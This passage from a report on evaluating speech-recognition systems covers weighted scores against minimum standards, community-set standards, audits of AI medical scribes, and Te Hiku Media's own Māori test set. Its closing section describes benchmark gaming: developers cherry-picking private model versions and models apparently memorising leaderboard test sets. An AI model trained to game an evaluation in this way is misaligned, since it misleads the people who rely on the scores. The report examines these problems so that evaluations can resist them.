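The weight WER needs for P to win depends on the units of the measures. In the units used here, P wins only if WER gets more than about 80% of the weight, so Q looks like the safe choice. If the clinic instead gave each measure's full weight to whichever system did better on it, P would win if WER had more than half the weight. With 60% on WER, the first method chooses Q and the second chooses P.

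A weighted sum also lets a good result on one measure offset a bad one on another. With equal weights, Q could invent text in 5% of clips instead of 0.1% and fully offset this by getting five more names in a hundred right, which few patients would accept.

### Minimum standards

Suppose the clinic and its patients had agreed on three requirements before the test. A system must get at least 80% of names right, invent text in no more than 2 clips per 1,000, and have a WER of 25% or less for every group. Q meets all three and P meets none. If several systems had passed, the clinic could have chosen the one with the lowest WER.

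The result still depends on where the clinic sets the standards. If it had asked for 60% of names, 10 inventions per 1,000 clips and a WER of 35%, both systems would have passed, and P would have won on WER. But patients can argue about standards more easily than about weights, because most people have an opinion on whether software should get four names out of five right, while almost nobody has one on whether names deserve a weight of 13.3%. A weighted sum also always produces a winner, whereas with standards the clinic can find that neither system is good enough, as it would here if it required 90% of names.

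A fixed limit needs a rule about chance, though. One invention in 1,000 clips is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.6 per 1,000, so this result doesn't show that Q meets the limit of 2 per 1,000. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 2,400 clips with only one invention. The clinic should decide beforehand whether the test must show that a system meets the limit or only that it doesn't clearly exceed it. For harmful errors the first rule seems right, even though it requires a larger test.

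### Who sets the standards, and when

The people who suffer the consequences of a mistake should have the most say. In the invented clinic, these are mainly the patients, along with the staff who act on the transcripts. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues propose a minimum panel of fluent speakers of each variety, a local expert in the field if the stakes are high, and one technical evaluator who calculates the scores. The speakers settle disagreements about errors and write down their reasons. Under this proposal, communities also help decide whether to deploy the system at all, and a release checklist states when not to use it.

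The panel should set the standards before anyone sees the results, because people can easily justify a 60% standard once their preferred system has scored 61%. It will need a rough idea of what is achievable, from published tests or a small pilot with recordings that it won't use again. The service that other speakers already get is a better starting point for the standards than people's expectations, which years of errors may have lowered.

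Cunningham and colleagues allow a small community to start with a modest set of recordings, as long as the report gives the numbers of speakers, utterances and minutes, the devices, and the recording conditions. They want larger samples and confidence intervals before anyone claims a system is ready for use. Where a community is too small for a full panel, they advise narrowing the claim and leaving the final judgement with the speakers. The proposal is sensible, but nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

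A strict standard can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Someone with aphasia who can't type may prefer a recogniser with a WER of 30% to none. That person can correct the text or stop using the software, while a patient whose clinic uses it may never see the transcript. It makes sense to set stricter standards for systems that institutions impose on people than for tools that people choose themselves.

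### Proposals for reporting

Teleki and colleagues' position paper criticises the ranking of recognisers by average WER. They want to keep using numbers but add more kinds of evidence, with a clear statement of which measures matter to whom and for what decision. Their proposal has three commitments.

The first commitment is to treat every benchmark as a partial measure and routinely report how the result changes with different voices, prompts, settings and types of task. For system P, evaluators might replace "8%" with "8% on a good phone, 14% on a cheap one". This is the easiest commitment to adopt because most of the work is rerunning a script.

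The second is to pair every average with at least one evaluation in which the people affected decide what evidence matters, how to judge success and how to interpret the outcome. This evaluation can be small. Teleki and colleagues suggest looking closely at a few individuals chosen for their differences, such as a person whose combination of health conditions means they can truthfully say "there is no one like me". No group average would describe that person. Such cases can reveal a failure but not how common it is, so they work best alongside the average, as proposed.

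The third commitment is to build interfaces as well as scores. A patient or a nurse could change the voice in a recording in a controlled way and see how the transcript changes. Teleki and colleagues argue that developers can't easily optimise for an interface, because it has no single score to raise. But the lack of a score also makes it hard to compare two products or to justify a purchase afterwards. Software that changes how a voice sounds doesn't change the speaker's grammar, so it would miss problems with forms like habitual "be". An interface is probably most useful for finding failures that evaluators then count in the ordinary way.

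Teleki and colleagues present all three as early ideas, and nobody has shown that they lead to better decisions.

In stakeholder-driven auditing, the people with a stake in a system decide what an audit examines, instead of answering questions that a developer or researcher has already chosen. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published *The case for stakeholder-driven AI auditing in automatic speech recognition* in March 2026. Mona Sloane, who is associated with that article, also worked on the aphasia audit, in which Mei and colleagues call for community-driven audits that can keep up with rapidly changing products.

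Clinicians, hospital managers and software companies all have a stake in a medical transcript, and they are usually better organised than patients. If an audit gave each stakeholder group one vote, these groups could easily outvote the people whose speech it is about. It would be safer to give speakers the final decision on how the system treats their speech, and the other groups a say on matters such as cost and record-keeping.

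### Audits that continue after release

A test before release can't permanently establish that a system is good enough, because products change and rare errors appear only with heavy use. AI scribes are the most pressing case. Medical Economics (2026) reports that 40% of 598 UK general practitioners surveyed were using them, in an average of 60% of their consultations. It also quotes the lead author of a recent review, who warns that "the experiences of patients are poorly considered".

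Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues propose audits of scribe software modelled on those for medical devices. The audits would use recordings that represent real patients and clinicians, apply measures beyond WER, and include research with both groups on what they need the software to do.

User reports are an easy way to learn about problems. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed the comments that doctors in a large US hospital system had typed into a scribe app. Of the comments related to safety, 18.5% concerned medication, such as misspelt drug names and wrong doses. Some doctors also reported that notes listed conditions the patient didn't have.

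These reports can't be used to calculate an error rate. The data covered 50,123 appointments with 470 doctors, but only 55 doctors left a comment, and one of them left 151 of the 467 comments. One category, about sleep medicine, seems to have come from a single specialist. Dai and colleagues point out that doctors may correct a mistake without reporting it, so a lack of comments doesn't mean the notes are accurate. They describe the comments as signals that problems exist.

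The comments also came from doctors, not patients. A doctor who misheard a patient's dialect in the same way as the software would not notice the error. Patients need to be able to see the note and report errors themselves.

Auditors can estimate a failure rate by checking notes themselves, but the result depends on how they check. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, examined 565 notes that three commercial scribes had written from 142 consultations. AI models proposed 13,678 possible errors. A filter for importance left 5,898, which two further models tried to refute, and 618 survived. Fox and colleagues put the failure rate at 24.8% after excluding invented identities and dates, which a real patient record would have filled in. A stricter or more lenient panel would have produced a different figure from the same notes. Fox and colleagues advise buyers to ask for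 "an error rate, under what instrument?"

The clinic in the example could rerun its test, with the original standards, whenever patients or staff report more than a set number of invented sentences in a month or the supplier changes the model. If the system failed, the clinic would stop using it. The contract has to allow this, so the clinic must consider it before buying.

### Who controls the test

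The owner of the recordings decides who can test a system, but the results affect its release only if someone with the power to block it acts on them. In most of the studies in this report, researchers or companies controlled both the recordings and the release. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, is one of the best-documented exceptions. It builds its own speech recogniser for te reo Māori, the Māori language, and answers to five tribes.

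Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, describe how the station held back a model whose WER had improved. The new version lost less text when a second person began to speak, which was the fault the team had set out to fix. But two or three language specialists read the transcripts as well as the scores and noticed that the model no longer handled a feature of the local dialect.

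Native speakers in the region often pronounce "wh" as "h", so they say "hakarongo" for "whakarongo" (to listen), but the standard spelling keeps the "wh". Earlier models handled this correctly, but the new one sometimes wrote "whakamua" (forward) as "haka mua", which combines the words for "dance" and "forward" and makes no sense. It also mixed up "ko" and "kua", two small words that can begin a sentence.

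The team treated these two faults differently. The "ko" and "kua" errors still produced grammatical sentences, so fixing them could wait for a later version. The "wh" error misrepresented the people the station was building the model for, so the team required a fix before release. They suspected that 930 hours of added English recordings had weakened the link between the sound "h" and the spelling "wh". They added about 90 hours of recordings rich in regional variation and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that mixed languages. This fixed the fault, and WER improved further.

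Nobody had written this standard down in advance because no earlier model had failed it, so pre-set standards aren't enough to judge a system. A reasonable rule is that speakers may add a reason to reject a system after reading its output, but nobody may drop a standard after seeing the scores.

Te Hiku also made its own test set, Te Taumata, which has 37 speakers and about 89,000 words, according to *Fit for our purpose, not yours* by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues. The Māori part of FLEURS, a widely used public test, appears to have only four speakers, two of whom pronounce the language poorly, and they read sentences translated from Wikipedia. The most important part of Te Taumata is the speech of four native speakers born before 1930, because the community's main aim is to restore the way that generation spoke. When a new model did better on these speakers but slightly worse on younger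 first-language speakers and on bilingual speech, the team accepted the loss. The same models scored steadily worse on FLEURS, so a buyer who relied on that test would have concluded that Te Hiku's models were deteriorating.

The station doesn't release Te Taumata, to protect the community's control over its language. Outsiders therefore can't check Te Hiku's report that its WER fell from 27% to 10%, and the organisation that made the model also made the test. Duncan and colleagues say that other groups working on Māori speech recognition contact them to share tools and benchmarks, which helps a little. The community could also run other developers' systems on its own computers and publish the scores without sharing any recordings. Most commercial services require customers to upload the audio, so for those the contract would have to forbid the company from keeping it.

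Te Hiku also uses a licence to control its tools. Developers who want to connect to the station's language software must sign a binding agreement that forbids surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori text or speech (Kukutai, 2024, *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*). People who contributed recordings keep ownership of them, according to the New Zealand news site The Spinoff.

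A licence binds only those who sign it. New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, as Kukutai notes, and its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy rights. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained Whisper on web audio that included 1,381 hours of te reo Māori. An agreement with Te Hiku would not have prevented this training.

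Most communities don't have their own radio archive and engineers, and will have to negotiate with a university or a company. They should settle three things in writing before anyone records a word:

1. Who owns the recordings, and can a speaker withdraw them later?
2. Who may publish the scores? A company shouldn't be able to suppress a bad result, and a community may want to withhold examples that identify someone.
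3. Who can stop a release, and on what grounds?

The Aboriginal English project still has no public answer to the third question.

### Objections to using many measures

Using many measures gives companies more chances to cherry-pick. P's supplier could truthfully advertise its lower WER, and Q's supplier its better results on names. The remedy is pre-registration, which means publishing a plan before the test that specifies the recordings, reference transcripts, measures and standards, and includes a promise to report every result. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) did part of this for a set of voice tests by fixing the recordings and scoring rules before anyone looked at a system's output. The report can still include discoveries like the "haka mua" error if it labels them as unplanned.

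A single score doesn't prevent cherry-picking. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, cites an audit that found companies had tested dozens of private versions of their models on a popular chatbot ranking and published the best. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions of a recogniser, and chance moves each WER by about half a percentage point. The best result will look almost a full point better than it should, which is far more than the gap between the top models on the Open ASR Leaderboard.

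Reporting many measures can make systems harder to compare, as engineers may object, and this is a good reason to keep WER as one line of the report. Readers know WER, and many older results give no other figure. The line should identify the reference transcript and the cleaning rules, or give a WER-Range if several references are acceptable. Cunningham and colleagues also intend their measures to supplement WER. Minimum standards make the other measures easier to read, because a buyer only has to check which systems passed.

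Missing results make systems harder to compare. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) examines a public ranking of Turkish speech recognisers that averages each model's results over only the tests it has taken. A developer could improve a model's average by skipping the hardest test. A report should therefore count a missing result as a failure to meet the standard.

Duncan and colleagues say that making their own test took significantly more effort than using an existing one. But evaluators can run the quickest checks first and stop when a system fails. P's results on names would have ruled it out before anyone spent days listening for invented text. A smaller test can also be enough. In *NitiBench+*, 500 questions spread evenly over 17 areas of law reproduced each model's score on all 1,670 to within 0.07 points. That was a test of text. A smaller speech test would need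 to keep enough speakers from every group, because a sample that reproduces the average could still give almost no information about the worst-served group.

The most serious objection is that developers will learn to score well on the new measures without improving the product. This is Goodhart's law, usually put as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. There is good evidence of it for WER. Ayllon and colleagues, who work at the voice company Hume AI, ran four checks on 11 models from the Open ASR Leaderboard:

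- They found recordings whose official transcript was wrong, and looked for models that repeated the mistake.
- They silenced names and numbers that nobody could guess, and looked for models that wrote them down anyway.
- They looked for models that matched a test set's choice between spellings such as "Mr." and "mister", which the audio can't reveal.
- They had synthetic voices read the corrected transcripts, once in a generic voice and once in a copy of the original speaker's.

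Most of the models failed at least one check. With the generic voice, the suspicious behaviour largely disappeared, which suggests that some models had memorised the recordings. These results are preliminary, come from a company with a commercial interest in voice software, and don't show how much memorising lowered each model's WER. But Srivastav and colleagues, who run the leaderboard, concede that they can't fully rule out that a model was trained on a test set.

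Using several measures makes this kind of gaming harder but doesn't prevent it, since a developer can train on a published list of names as easily as on a published recording. A hidden test set, which developers never see, is a better defence. The Turkish ranking has two. A model that its developers had trained further on 997 hours of speech won every public test that its training data covered, but it lost on a hidden set of noisy real-world recordings and only tied on a hidden medical set.

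A hidden test set becomes less reliable with use, because every published score reveals a little about the answers. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes this problem in competitions generally. By 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems that solve puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, and they acknowledged the risk that entrants had adapted to those tasks. Organisers can limit how often each developer submits a system and keep spare test material. *NitiBench+* has 672 questions in reserve to replace its hidden test set if it leaks. It also releases a practice set, and a model that does much better on the practice set than on the hidden one has probably trained on the practice set.

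A community with 37 recorded speakers can't set aside a large hidden test set, and any recordings it holds back can't be used for training. It may instead have to record a few new people for each major test. The recordings need to be hidden only from developers, so if the community holds them, its members can listen and judge whether the test reflects how they talk.
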